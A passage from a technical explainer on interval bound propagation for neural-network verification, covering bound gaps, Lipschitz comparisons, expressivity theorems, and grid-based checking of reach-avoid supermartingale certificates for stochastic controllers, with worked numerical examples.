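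The bound can still be exact on some cells, because a ReLU whose input is negative throughout a cell outputs 0 there and blocks every path that runs through that ReLU. Above the diagonal x1 = x2, the example network's second ReLU is always 0, so x1 affects the output through only one path. On the cell [0, 0.5] × [0.5, 1], IBP returns a lower bound of 1.5, which equals V(0, 0.5).

### How the gap shrinks with the cell

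Divide the unit square into cells of side w and take one from the bottom row, [a, a + w] × [0, w]. The smallest value of x1 + x2 in this cell is a, and the largest value of x1 − x2 is a + w. The lower bound is therefore

a − (a + w) + 1 = 1 − w.

The true minimum is 1, which V takes everywhere along the bottom edge, so the bound is too low by w for every cell in the row.

| Side w | Cells in the unit square | Lower bound in the bottom row | Gap |
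|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The same calculation gives a gap of w for every cell on or below the diagonal and no gap for the cells above it. On a ten-by-ten grid, the IBP bound is therefore 0.1 too low on 55 cells and exact on the other 45. Many of the 55 contain no unstable ReLU. On [0.5, 0.6] × [0, 0.1], for example, both ReLUs have positive inputs throughout, so V is 2·x2 + 1 and its minimum is 1. A method that tracked linear functions of the inputs would find this minimum exactly, but IBP returns 0.9.

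With a threshold of 0.9, the margin in the bottom row is 0.1, and cells of side 0.1 are just small enough to prove the property. With a threshold of 1, the margin is 0. The property still holds, since V is at least 1 everywhere in the unit square, but splitting cells further cannot prove it, because the IBP bound for the bottom row is 1 − w, which is below 1 for any positive cell side w.

### Comparison with Lipschitz bounds

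For any ReLU network, the gap shrinks at least in proportion to the cell's width. The proof compares IBP with another way of bounding V, which starts from the value at the cell's centre c and bounds how much V can change between c and the cell's edge.

If the distance between two inputs is their largest difference in any coordinate, every point of the cell is within ρ of the centre c, where ρ is the cell's largest radius. If L is a Lipschitz constant of V for this distance, V stays between V(c) − Lρ and V(c) + Lρ on the cell. Multiplying by a weight matrix W enlarges distances by at most a factor of ‖W‖, the largest row sum of |W|. An activation function with slope between 0 and 1, such as ReLU, does not enlarge them further. The product of ‖W‖ over all layers is therefore a Lipschitz constant.

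With this L, the IBP interval always lies inside [V(c) − Lρ, V(c) + Lρ]. The proof goes layer by layer. Let y be the vector of values at some layer when the input is c, and suppose that the IBP limits at this layer satisfy l ≥ y − s and u ≤ y + s in every coordinate, for some number s. At the input layer this is true with s = ρ. Consider a neuron in the next layer with weights wj and bias b, and let z be its value before activation when the input is c, so z = Σ wj·yj + b. Its IBP lower limit is the smallest value of the affine function over the box from l to u. That box lies inside the box from y − s to y + s, so the lower limit is at least

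z − s·Σ|wj| ≥ z − s‖W‖.

The activation function f is increasing and has slope at most 1, so

f(z − s‖W‖) ≥ f(z) − s‖W‖.

The lower limit after activation is therefore at most s‖W‖ below the neuron's value for the input c. By the same argument, the upper limit is at most s‖W‖ above that value. The assumption thus holds at the next layer with s‖W‖ in place of s, and at the output s has grown to Lρ. *Interval Bound Interpolation for Few-shot Learning with Few Tasks* (2022) contains a similar lemma, in which the output limits stay within some constant times the input radius. The proof above shows that the constant can be L.

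Both weight matrices of the example network have norm 2, so L is 4. On the unit square ρ is 0.5, and the value at the centre is V(0.5, 0.5) = 1 − 0 + 1 = 2. The Lipschitz interval is therefore [0, 4], and IBP returns [0, 3]. The lower ends agree, but the upper ends differ because of the second ReLU, whose output is 0 at the centre. The Lipschitz calculation uses the range [−1, 1] for that output, although a ReLU never returns a negative number. IBP applies the ReLU to the limits of its input and gets [0, 1]. In larger networks IBP also gives a tighter interval because it uses each neuron's own row sum, while the norm uses the largest row sum in the layer.

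Since the true minimum is at most V(c), the gap is at most Lρ. A cell with margin m therefore passes whenever ρ ≤ m/L. This guarantee is usually pessimistic. For the example network, it limits the gap to 2w, twice the gap in the bottom row. For a network with three layers of norm 10, L is 1,000, so a cell with margin 0.1 is guaranteed to pass only if its radius is at most 0.0001, though much larger cells may pass.

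Lipschitz bounds can beat IBP when distance is measured differently. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the product of spectral norms as arguably the most popular Lipschitz bound for large networks, though often a very conservative one. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector's Euclidean length. Both layers of the example network have spectral norm √2, so the product is 2, and the corners of the unit square are about 0.707 from its centre. The output is 2 at the centre, so it can't fall below about 2 − 1.414 = 0.586 anywhere in the square. IBP's lower bound of 0 caused a false alarm at the threshold of 0.5, but this bound is high enough to prove that the output stays above it. For ten layers of H, the spectral norms give a radius of about 45r, compared with 1,024r from IBP and an exact radius of 32r.

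In other cases IBP gives the tighter bound. The Euclidean distance from the centre of a box to its corner grows with the square root of the number of inputs, and for an image of 784 pixels it is 28 times the change allowed in each pixel. If a neuron depends on only one of those pixels, IBP bounds it exactly and the spectral norm gives an interval 28 times too wide. Both lower bounds are valid, so a verifier can compute both and keep the higher one.

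### Some network always has tight bounds

The example of the two networks for one function suggests rewriting a loose network as a tight one. A theorem by Baader and colleagues shows that a suitable network always exists, if a small error is acceptable. Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and let δ be any positive number. Then there is a ReLU network N such that, for every box B in the set,

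[min f + δ, max f − δ] ⊆ IBP interval of N on B ⊆ [min f − δ, max f + δ],

where the minimum and maximum are those of f over B. If B is a single point, IBP returns the value of N, so N(x) is within δ of f(x). The true minimum of N over any box is therefore at most min f + δ, and its lower bound is at least min f − δ. The gap is at most 2δ on every box, however wide.

Baader and colleagues build the network by cutting the graph of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. Each slice gets its own sub-network of local bumps, and an outer ReLU clips the sub-network's output to the height of the slice. However loose the intervals inside a sub-network are, it can add at most δ/2 to the error. At most two slices cause an error at each end of the output interval, so the total error at each end is at most δ. Their example uses five slices of height 0.8 for f(x) = −x³ + 3x on [−2, 2], so δ is 1.6. On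 [−1, 1], where f ranges over [−2, 2], IBP returns [−2, 1.2] for the network.

Wang and colleagues prove the same statement for a wide class of activation functions, which they call squashable. A function is squashable if it never decreases and levels off at different finite values on the left and right, as the sigmoid and tanh do. It is also squashable if copies of it can be combined into such a function. ReLU qualifies in the second way, because ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) is 0 for x ≤ −1 and 1 for x ≥ 0.

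The theorem shows that a network with tight interval bounds exists, but a verifier has to bound the network it is given. Wang and colleagues note that both constructions are exponential in the size of the input domain, and they show that no efficient construction exists for all functions unless coNP is contained in NP, which complexity theorists generally doubt. Their argument uses the problem of finding, to within δ, the range of a given network whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. This problem is hard when δ is less than 1/2, and trivial otherwise because guessing 1/2 for both ends is always close enough. If the given network could be quickly turned into one with tight interval bounds, a single IBP pass on the new network would solve the hard case.

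### Every network leaves something unproved

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) considers a classifier with one input, whose output must be negative at −2, positive at 0 and negative at 2. The output must also keep the right sign within a distance ε of each point, for every ε below 1. These intervals do not touch, because neighbouring points are 2 apart. The network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 − |x|, meets the requirement. But the paper proves that there is no feed-forward ReLU network, of any size or shape, for which IBP can verify the requirement for every ε below 1.

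The proof starts from the points −1 and 1, where V must change sign and therefore, because it is continuous, must be 0. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network with one input takes the same value at two points, there is a smaller interval strictly between them on which the IBP interval contains that value. So there is an interval [a, b] with −1 < a and b < 1 for which IBP cannot rule out an output of 0. Enlarging a box never narrows its IBP interval, so IBP also fails on every [−ε, ε] that contains [a, b], including some with ε below 1. The general theorem covers any number of inputs and any closed and bounded set of points that share an output.

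A stronger limit applies to networks with one hidden layer. Suppose the data points are at 2, 4, 6 and so on, their labels alternate between −1 and 1, and the network must output the exact label at each point. For any radius α between 0 and 1, IBP cannot prove that the network's output has the right sign within α of every point if there are at least 2/α + 5 points (with 2/α rounded up). For a radius of 0.5, nine points are enough to make IBP fail, even though some one-hidden-layer networks classify all these intervals correctly.

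### Why the theorems do not contradict each other

For any tolerance δ, the approximation theorem gives a network whose bounds are accurate to within δ on every box. The impossibility theorem instead starts with a fixed network and shows that some box has a margin smaller than the network's remaining error. The three-point task always has such a box because the minimum of 1 − |x| over [−ε, ε] is 1 − ε, which approaches 0 as ε approaches 1, so no fixed δ is below all the margins.

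The function 1 − |x| shows both results at work. For 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) on [−ε, ε], each ReLU has the interval [0, ε], so the lower bound is 1 − 2ε. IBP can prove that the output is positive only if ε is below 0.5. Now cut the part of the graph above zero into two slices of height 0.5, in the manner of Baader and colleagues:

ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)) + ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(−x − 0.5)) − ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1).

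This network also equals 1 − |x| everywhere. The first term is the upper slice, the second term is the lower slice, and the last two terms produce the negative values beyond −1 and 1. For ε between 0.5 and 1, the upper slice contributes a lower limit of 0. The lower slice contributes 0.5 − 2(ε − 0.5) = 1.5 − 2ε as long as this is positive, which it is for ε below 0.75. With N slices of height 1/N, the same calculation gives a limit of 1 − 1/(2N):

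| Slices | IBP proves a positive output for every ε below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 0.99 |

IBP proves the negative sign around −2 and 2 for every ε below 1, regardless of the number of slices. Adding slices brings the limit on ε for the middle point arbitrarily close to 1, which fits the approximation theorem, but no finite number of slices brings it to 1, in line with the impossibility theorem. The result for one hidden layer is also consistent with the approximation theorem, because the sliced networks need a second hidden layer to clip each slice.

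The approximation theorem excludes δ = 0, which corresponds to exact bounds on every box. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows that every monotone, piecewise linear function of one input has a ReLU network with exact bounds, but that the maximum of two inputs has none. This is surprising because the maximum never falls when an input rises, so its minimum over a box is always at the lower corner. The usual network for the maximum is x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), in which x2 reaches the output by two paths of opposite sign. On the cell [1, 2] × [0, 1], IBP gives this network a lower bound of 0, although the true minimum is 1.

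The failure for the maximum also occurs with the most precise method that bounds each ReLU separately by linear functions. Bounding all the neurons of a layer jointly does not always remove the problem. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that for any number T there is a ReLU network on which even the best such method, working one layer at a time, returns a lower bound at least T below the true minimum.

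## Checking a certificate over a grid of cells

The verifier of Žikelić and colleagues uses cell bounds from the same grid in several inequalities. A loose bound can make the proof fail in some of them, but in another it mostly adds computing time.

The system moves in discrete steps. At each step, a controller π maps the state x to an action π(x), and the next state is f(x, π(x), ω), where ω is a random disturbance with a known distribution. The goal is to prove that, from every state in an initial set, the system has probability at least p of reaching a target set without entering an unsafe set.

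### The four conditions

A reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM) is a continuous function V of the state that satisfies four conditions:

1. Nonnegativity: V(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
2. Initial condition: V(x) ≤ 1 at every initial state.
3. Safety: V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
4. Expected decrease: there is a number ε > 0 such that E[V(f(x, π(x), ω))] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state x outside the target set with V(x) < 1/(1 − p).

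E is the average over the disturbance ω. Žikelić and colleagues also require the decrease where V equals exactly 1/(1 − p), but their proof does not use that case.

We can show that these conditions give probability p by following V along a run of the system until the system reaches the target or V reaches 1/(1 − p). V is never negative, so it cannot keep falling by ε on average forever, and the run stops with probability 1. V starts at 1 or less and its average never rises, so its average at the stopping time is at most 1. If more than a fraction 1 − p of the runs ended with V at 1/(1 − p) or higher, those runs alone would push the average above 1, so at least a fraction p must end in the target. These runs avoid the unsafe set, because entering it would require V to reach 1/(1 − p). For p = 0.9, V would have to climb from 1 or less to 10, which can happen in at most one run in ten.

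The argument requires p < 1, because 1/(1 − p) is undefined at p = 1. The exception is a task with no unsafe set, where the decrease condition alone proves that the system reaches the target with probability 1.

The softplus at the output of V guarantees nonnegativity, so the verifier only has to check the other three conditions.

### Bounds on initial and unsafe cells

For each cell that overlaps the initial set, the verifier computes an upper bound on V and checks that it is at most 1. For each cell that overlaps the unsafe set, it computes a lower bound and checks that it is at least 1/(1 − p). If all these cells pass, the initial and safety conditions hold.

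A loose bound can cause a false alarm in either check, and a single one keeps the verifier from accepting a valid certificate.

Cells that only partly overlap the unsafe set also make the check stricter than necessary, because it covers the whole cell, including states outside the unsafe set where V is allowed to be lower. A verifier can avoid this by placing grid lines along the edges of the set. This is possible in all three tasks that Žikelić and colleagues study, because the initial and unsafe sets consist of boxes.

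### Lower bounds as a filter

The decrease condition applies only outside the target set and only where V is below 1/(1 − p). The verifier therefore computes a lower bound on V over each cell that is not entirely inside the target set, and keeps the cell if the bound is below 1/(1 − p). This keeps every cell that contains a point where the condition applies, because if V is below 1/(1 − p) anywhere in a cell, the lower bound is too.

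A loose bound makes the filter keep cells that it could have dropped. One example is the network V(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) + 1 on the unit square, with p = 0.5 and therefore a threshold of 2. If we divide the square into 16 cells of side 0.25 and ignore the target set, the true minimum is below 2 in 11 cells. The IBP bound is below 2 in 13 cells, because it is 0.25 too low in every cell on or below the diagonal.

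Testing the two extra cells usually just takes more time. Even a lower bound of 0 everywhere would be sound, though the verifier would then have to test the whole region outside the target. But an extra test can also fail, because a valid certificate need not decrease where V is above the threshold. The proof requires every selected grid point to pass, so one such failure blocks it.

### The decrease test

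Since both the controller and V are neural networks, there is in general no formula for the average value of V after one step. Žikelić and colleagues therefore test the decrease at the corners of the selected cells and use Lipschitz constants to cover the states in between. The grid has mesh τ, which means that every state is within distance τ of some grid point. Distance here is the sum of the differences in the coordinates. At each selected grid point x̃, the verifier checks that

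E[V(f(x̃, π(x̃), ω))] < V(x̃) − τK, where K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1),

and L_V, L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants of V, f and π.

The allowance τK covers two changes that can occur between x̃ and a state x within distance τ:

- The controller's action changes by at most L_π·τ, so the state and action together change by at most (L_π + 1)τ. The next state then changes by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ, and the value of V there by at most L_V·L_f(L_π + 1)τ.
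- V(x) may be lower than V(x̃) by up to L_V·τ.

The two amounts add up to τK, so if the expected drop at x̃ is larger than τK, the expected drop at x is positive. There are finitely many grid points, so the smallest surplus over τK among them can serve as the ε in the decrease condition.

The allowance determines how fine the grid must be. With L_V = 5, L_f = 1 and L_π = 2, for example, K is 20, and a mesh of 0.001 gives an allowance of 0.02. One task's state space is a square of side 3, so a grid with this mesh has about 9 million points. Halving the mesh would halve the allowance but quadruple the number of points. Smaller Lipschitz constants allow a coarser grid, which is why Žikelić and colleagues add a penalty for large ones to the training loss.

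### Bounding the expectation

The left side of the test is an average over infinitely many disturbances. Sampling would only estimate it, with some chance of error, so the verifier uses IBP again. It divides the possible disturbances into cells N1, …, Nk and computes an upper bound u_i on the next value of V for each cell N_i. The average is then at most

P(N1)·u1 + … + P(Nk)·uk,

where P(N_i) is the probability that the disturbance falls in N_i.

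To apply the test to the example network, suppose there is no controller and each step multiplies both coordinates by a random number ω, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. At x̃ = (0.4, 0.8), V is 2.2. After one step it is 1 + 1.2ω, which averages 1.6. If ω lies between a and b, IBP's upper bound is 1 + 1.2b. Dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into k equal parts and averaging the bounds therefore gives an upper bound of 1.6 + 0.6/k on the average of V after one step.

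For this distance, the network has L_V = 2, the step has L_f = 1, and L_π = 0. So K = 2·(1 + 1) = 4, and the test requires the bound to be below 2.2 − 4τ.

| Parts | Bound on the average | Test passes for a mesh below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | never |
| 4 | 1.75 | 0.1125 |
| 10 | 1.66 | 0.135 |
| 100 | 1.606 | 0.1485 |

With the exact average, the limit would be 0.15. Using 100 parts instead of 10 takes ten times as many IBP passes per grid point but allows only a slightly coarser grid.

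*Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* tests this kind of bound on a randomly disturbed pendulum. It compares the bound at 100 random states with the average of V over 1,000 sampled next states. The bound was tight even with a modest number of cells, and it approached the sampled average as the number of cells grew.

The detailed formula in both papers weights each upper bound by the volume of the largest disturbance cell, not by the cell's probability. The two agree if the disturbance is uniform over a region of volume 1 and all cells have the same size. But the tasks use triangular noise between −1 and 1. In one dimension, the volumes then add up to 2, so using them directly would double the bound for a constant V. A standard change of variables avoids this by writing each independent disturbance as a function of a uniform random number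 between 0 and 1. It also handles unbounded noise.

### A certificate that needs no computed minimum

*Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, an earlier paper by the same four researchers, proves the simpler property that the system reaches a target region with probability 1 and stays there. It assumes that the system cannot leave the region once inside. The certificate, a ranking supermartingale, must be nonnegative and decrease by at least ε on average outside the region, with no conditions involving an unsafe set or a threshold.

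This verifier only checks the decrease condition at the grid points, with the same allowance τK. It does not need to compute a lower bound on V, because the proof only requires that one exists. V is continuous and the state space is closed and bounded, so V never falls below some number −m. Adding m to V makes it nonnegative and preserves the decrease condition, because m appears on both sides.

If the user also wants to know how long the system takes, they need a value for m. The expected number of steps to reach the region from x is at most (V(x) + m)/ε. For example, if V(x) + m is 2 and ε is 0.01, the system takes at most 200 steps on average. A lower bound from IBP can supply m, and a loose lower bound only raises the limit on the expected number of steps.

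The certificates in the experiments had one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. Including training, the runs took 559 seconds for a two-dimensional system with a mesh of 0.002 and 176 seconds for an inverted pendulum with a mesh of 0.01. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which the paper lists as a limitation.

### From cell bounds to a probability

Cell bounds can also tell the user which probability a finished certificate supports. Let m be a lower bound on V over the whole state space, M an upper bound over the initial set, and U a lower bound over the unsafe set. Žikelić and colleagues replace V by (V − m)/(M − m), which is nonnegative everywhere and at most 1 on the initial set. On the unsafe set it is at least (U − m)/(M − m), so the certified probability is

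1 − (M − m)/(U − m).

Here a loose bound lowers the certified probability. Suppose that the example network satisfies the decrease condition, that the initial set is [0, 0.5] × [0, 0.25] and that the unsafe set is [0.75, 1] × [0.75, 1]. The exact values are m = 1, M = 1.5 and U = 2.5, which give a probability of 2/3. With cells of side w, IBP returns m = 1 − w, M = 1.5 + w and U = 2.5 − w:

| Side w | m | M | U | Certified probability |
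|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 33.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.55 | 2.45 | 60.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.51 | 2.49 | 65.3% |
| exact | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 66.7% |

The calculation assumes that V decreases wherever it is below U. If U is higher than the original threshold 1/(1 − p), the verifier must also check that V decreases in the cells where it lies between the two values before the higher probability is established.

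### Results in 2022

Žikelić and colleagues used two hidden layers of 128 ReLUs in both the controllers and the certificates. They first trained each controller with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Training and verification then alternated for up to three hours. After each failed check, the program added the grid points that caused the failure to the training data, retrained both networks and used a finer grid. A run that reached the time limit ended without an answer.

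All three tasks have two state variables and random disturbances. One is a linear system with limits on the control action, one is an inverted pendulum, and in the third an agent has to reach a target while avoiding two obstacles. For comparison, Žikelić and colleagues also trained ranking supermartingales, which ignore the unsafe set, then calculated the probability from cell bounds.

| Task | Ranking supermartingale | RASM |
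|---|---|---|
| 2D system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | failed | 90.4% |

These are the highest probabilities that each method verified. The controllers may succeed more often, because both the certificate and the bounds can be conservative. The pendulum results show why training has to take the unsafe set into account. If V is at most 1 on the initial states, verifying a probability of 92.1% requires V to be at least 12.7 on the unsafe set, while 47.9% requires only 1.9. Nothing in the training of a ranking supermartingale pushes V up on the unsafe set.

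In a second experiment, the controllers received only 20 iterations of initial training instead of 100. With the controller fixed, the method found no valid certificate for any task. When it could also adjust the controller, it verified 96.7% for the 2D system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but failed on the pendulum. A failure with a fixed controller may be due to the certificate or the grid, so it does not show that the controller is unsafe.

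### The cell's lower bound in the decrease test

*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* changes the decrease test. Each grid point x̃ is now the centre of a cell, and the test becomes

E[V(f(x̃, π(x̃), ω))] < V_LB(x̃) − τK, where K = L_V·L_f(L_π + 1)

and V_LB(x̃) is the IBP lower bound over the cell. The new K is smaller by L_V. The old test subtracted L_V·τ because V might be lower elsewhere in the cell, and V_LB already accounts for that. The change helps because IBP usually bounds V more tightly than a Lipschitz constant does.

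For the example network and the cell centred at (0.4, 0.8), V_LB is 2.2 − τ and the new K is 2, so the right side is 2.2 − 3τ instead of 2.2 − 4τ. With ten disturbance cells, the test now passes for any mesh below 0.18 instead of 0.135. A uniform grid at the new limit would need about 44% fewer points than one at the old limit. At (0.8, 0.4), on the other side of the diagonal, V_LB is 1.8 − 2τ and the two tests are equally strict.

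If the lower bound is too loose, the decrease test itself can now fail. Previously, the bound only determined which cells to test.

The test still needs Lipschitz constants to bound how much the next value of V varies within the cell. Using IBP for this part too would require simple upper and lower bounds on the system's dynamics f, and the paper does not explore this option.

### Logarithmic certificates

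High probabilities require steep certificates. In the pendulum task of Žikelić and colleagues, the initial and unsafe sets are 0.3 apart. For p = 0.9999, V must rise from at most 1 to at least 10,000 over that distance, so L_V is at least 9,999/0.3 = 33,330. The allowance τK grows with L_V, so the grid must be extremely fine.

A logarithmic RASM, a network V whose exponential is an ordinary RASM, avoids this. Its conditions are V(x) ≤ 0 on the initial set, V(x) ≥ log(1/(1 − p)) on the unsafe set, and

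log E[exp(V(f(x, π(x), ω)))] ≤ V(x) − ε

at every state outside the target set where V is below log(1/(1 − p)). For p = 0.9999, the threshold is only about 9.2, so the minimum L_V in the pendulum task falls from 33,330 to about 31. V may also be negative, since its exponential is always positive.

The grid test becomes

log E[exp(V(f(x̃, π(x̃), ω)))] < V_LB(x̃) − τK.

To see why the check is sound, consider a state x in the cell around x̃. For any disturbance, the next value of V from x is at most τK higher than from x̃, so its exponential is larger by a factor of at most e^(τK). This bound is the same for every disturbance, so it also holds for the average of the exponentials. The logarithm of that average is therefore at most τK higher from x than from x̃.

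The logarithmic condition is harder to satisfy when the system is noisy. Suppose the next value of V is equally likely to be v − 1 or v + 1. Its average is v, but the logarithm of the average of exp(V) is about v + 0.43, so V(x) has to be about 0.43 higher to pass. According to the paper, the smaller threshold outweighs this in practice.

### Experiments up to 99.9999%

The experiments in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* combine logarithmic certificates with tighter Lipschitz constants. The usual constant is the product of the layers' norms, which is 5·2 = 10 for a network with weight matrices A1, with rows (4, −1) and (−1, 1), and A2 = (1, 2). Weighting each neuron suitably in the norms lowers the constant to 6, the largest entry of |A2|·|A1|. Writing ReLU(z) as z/2 + |z|/2 lowers it further to 4, because positive and negative weights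 can cancel in the part that comes from z/2.

All networks had three hidden layers of 128 neurons. Each setting ran ten times with a 30-minute limit and counted as solved if at least eight runs finished. The baseline used ordinary RASMs and the usual Lipschitz constants on the same hardware.

| Task | Highest probability with baseline | Baseline time | Time for 99.9999% with both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
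| Linear system | 99.9% | 699 s | 42 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | none | – | 175 s |
| Pendulum | 80% | 721 s | 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 80% | 252 s | 137 s |

The times are averages and exclude the initial training of the controller. The baseline's 80% on the pendulum is lower than the 92.1% from 2022, but the earlier experiment allowed three hours. The baseline also included the cell's lower bound in the decrease test, so the table does not measure the effect of including it.

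Most of the improvement came from using logarithmic certificates. On their own, they reached 99.9999% on every task in the table except the harder layout, where they reached 99%. The tighter Lipschitz constants alone reached 99.99% on the linear system, 99% on collision avoidance and 90% on the pendulum, and verified nothing on the harder layout.

Each cell in these runs had its own mesh size, which the verifier reduced if a test failed without revealing a real violation. A typical task took 3 to 10 rounds of verification at about 20 seconds each.

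The training loss also contains an allowance with its own mesh, which was 0.0005 or 0.001 in a further experiment. That experiment started from controllers trained with four other reinforcement learning algorithms, without a penalty for large Lipschitz constants. Where the method reliably verified 99.9999%, average times ranged from about one to twelve minutes. No single set of training settings worked for every task.

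More state variables make the problem much harder, because a grid with 100 divisions per axis has 10,000 cells in two dimensions, a million in three and 100 million in four. The method verified 99.9999% for one system with three state variables in about 454 seconds. For a planar robot, which also has three state variables, it verified 99.99% in 400 seconds but failed at 99.9999%. In a preliminary test with four state variables, it verified 99.99% within 90 minutes in only five of ten runs.

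## Telling false alarms from real violations

A flagged cell may contain a real violation or be a false alarm caused by a loose bound. To find out which, the verifier can search the cell for a point whose value is low enough to be a violation, or split the cell into smaller ones, which have tighter bounds.

### The procedure for a flagged cell

The verifier repeats four steps:

1. Evaluate V at the centre of the cell, at its corners and at points found by gradient descent.
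2. If one of these values is below the threshold, report that point as a real violation and stop.
3. Otherwise, split the cell and compute a lower bound for each part.
4. Drop the parts whose bound reaches the threshold, and return to step 1 with the rest.

The search ends when no flagged cells remain, when a point refutes the claim, or when the verifier reaches a limit on time or cell size. In the last case, the remaining cells are undecided.

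The verifier does not need to recheck a dropped cell, because cutting a box into smaller boxes cannot lower its IBP bound. But if training changes the network V, the earlier bounds no longer apply and every cell needs a new one.

Testing a point takes little computation, about half as much as an IBP pass. But a cell with n inputs has 2^n corners, which is 4 for two inputs, 64 for six and over a million for twenty. With many inputs, the verifier can instead use the gradient of V at the centre to choose a single corner to test. It takes the lower end of each coordinate in which V rises and the upper end of each coordinate in which V falls. If the signs of the gradient's components stay the same throughout the cell, V reaches its minimum over the cell at this corner.

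Gradient descent is useful when the minimum lies inside the cell. For example, the network ReLU(x − 0.3) + ReLU(0.3 − x) equals |x − 0.3|. On the interval [0, 1], its values are 0.3 and 0.7 at the ends and 0.2 at the centre, so with a threshold of 0.1, none of these points is a violation. The slope at the centre is 1, and two downhill steps of 0.1 lead to x = 0.3, where the network equals 0, which is below the threshold.

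### What counts as a real violation

A tested point shows a real violation only if it lies in the set where the threshold applies. Suppose the example network V(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) + 1 must be at least 1.1 on the part of the unit square where x2 is at least 0.2. The cell [0, 0.5] × [0, 0.5] overlaps this set. V equals 1 at the cell's corner (0, 0), but that corner lies outside the set, where V is allowed to be below 1.1. The smallest value of V inside the set is 1.2, so the property holds.

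*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* uses the term "hard violation" for a grid point that proves V is not a valid certificate, such as an initial state where V exceeds the permitted maximum. If only the upper bound on V over the surrounding cell exceeds the maximum, the violation is not hard, and a smaller cell may remove it.

Failing the expected-decrease test doesn't prove a violation, because the verifier compares V with an upper bound on its average next value. In the earlier example with a random shrinking step, the test fails with a single disturbance cell, although V falls from 2.2 to 1.6 on average. The verifier can compute a lower bound on the average next value by averaging IBP's lower limits over the same disturbance cells. If that bound is at least V, the violation is real.

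### A false alarm: threshold 0.75

The example network has a lower bound of 0 on the whole unit square, so a verifier with a threshold of 0.75 flags the square. V is 2 at the centre and 1, 1, 2 and 3 at the corners, all above 0.75, so the verifier cuts the square into four.

| Cell side | Bounds computed | Results | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 2 |
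| 0.25 | 8 | 0.75 in four cells, 1.25 in four cells | 0 |

The two upper cells pass after the first split. The two lower cells need another split, and then all eight of their parts pass. The verifier has computed 13 bounds, and its proof has 10 cells, two of side 0.5 and eight of side 0.25. A uniform grid that proves the same property has 16 cells.

Halving every coordinate produces 2^n parts, which is 64 in six dimensions. Halving one coordinate produces only two, but the verifier has to choose the right coordinate. For a box on the bottom edge of the unit square, the IBP bound is 1 minus the box's width in x1, whatever its height. Halving x1 twice therefore gives four vertical strips, each with a bound of 0.75. This proof takes 7 bounds and has 4 cells. Halving x2 would not help, because the strip along the bottom edge would still have a bound of 0 however thin it was.

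The difference comes from the corners that IBP uses. It takes the smallest value of x1 + x2 from (0, 0) and the largest value of x1 − x2 from (1, 0). These corners differ only in x1, so only a cut in x1 brings them closer together. In a larger network, the verifier can try cutting each coordinate and keep the cut that raises the lower of the two new bounds the most. This takes 2n passes per cell for n inputs, or 12 in six dimensions.

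### A real violation: threshold 1.1

With a threshold of 1.1, the violation is real, because V is 1 at the corner (0, 0). The verifier can confirm this with one bound and at most a handful of evaluations.

If the verifier tested only the centres of cells, it would take longer to find a violation. The lowest value at any centre is 1 + w for cells of side w, because the centres in the bottom row are w/2 above the edge. This is 1.125 for w = 1/8 and 1.0625 for w = 1/16, so the first violation would appear at a side of 1/16. By then the verifier would have computed 29 bounds on larger cells.

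Evaluating V at corners works so well here because V never decreases on the unit square when an input increases, so each cell's minimum is at its lower left corner. On other networks, the centre may be the better choice. For example, |x − 0.5| on [0, 1] has its minimum at the centre and its maximum at both ends.

If the verifier tested no points, it could never confirm a violation, because a lower bound can only prove that a cell is harmless. The bound in the bottom row is 1 − w for every w, so the verifier would flag and split these cells forever.

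### A true property without a proof: threshold 1

With a threshold of 1, the property is true with a margin of 0, so no point can refute it. Splitting can't prove it either, because the bound in the bottom row always stays below 1. The search therefore runs until it reaches its limit.

After k rounds of splitting, the verifier has computed 2^(k+2) − 3 bounds and proved all of the square except the 2^k flagged cells in the bottom row. After ten rounds, this comes to 4,093 bounds and 1,024 flagged cells, which form a strip less than 0.001 high. In the strip, V is at least 1 − 1/1,024, or about 0.999, so the proof is complete if the user can accept a threshold of 0.999.

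A verifier can often recognise this case early. Let v be the lowest value it has found in a cell, b the lower bound and c the threshold. If v is close to the true minimum and the gap shrinks in proportion to the cell's side, the side must shrink by a factor of about

(v − c)/(v − b).

For the unit square with a threshold of 0.75, the factor is (1 − 0.75)/(1 − 0) = 0.25, and cells of side 0.25 do prove the property. With a threshold of 0.99, the factor is 0.01. With a threshold of 1, it is 0, so no amount of splitting is likely to be enough. The factor is an estimate and not part of the proof, because the true minimum may be lower than v.

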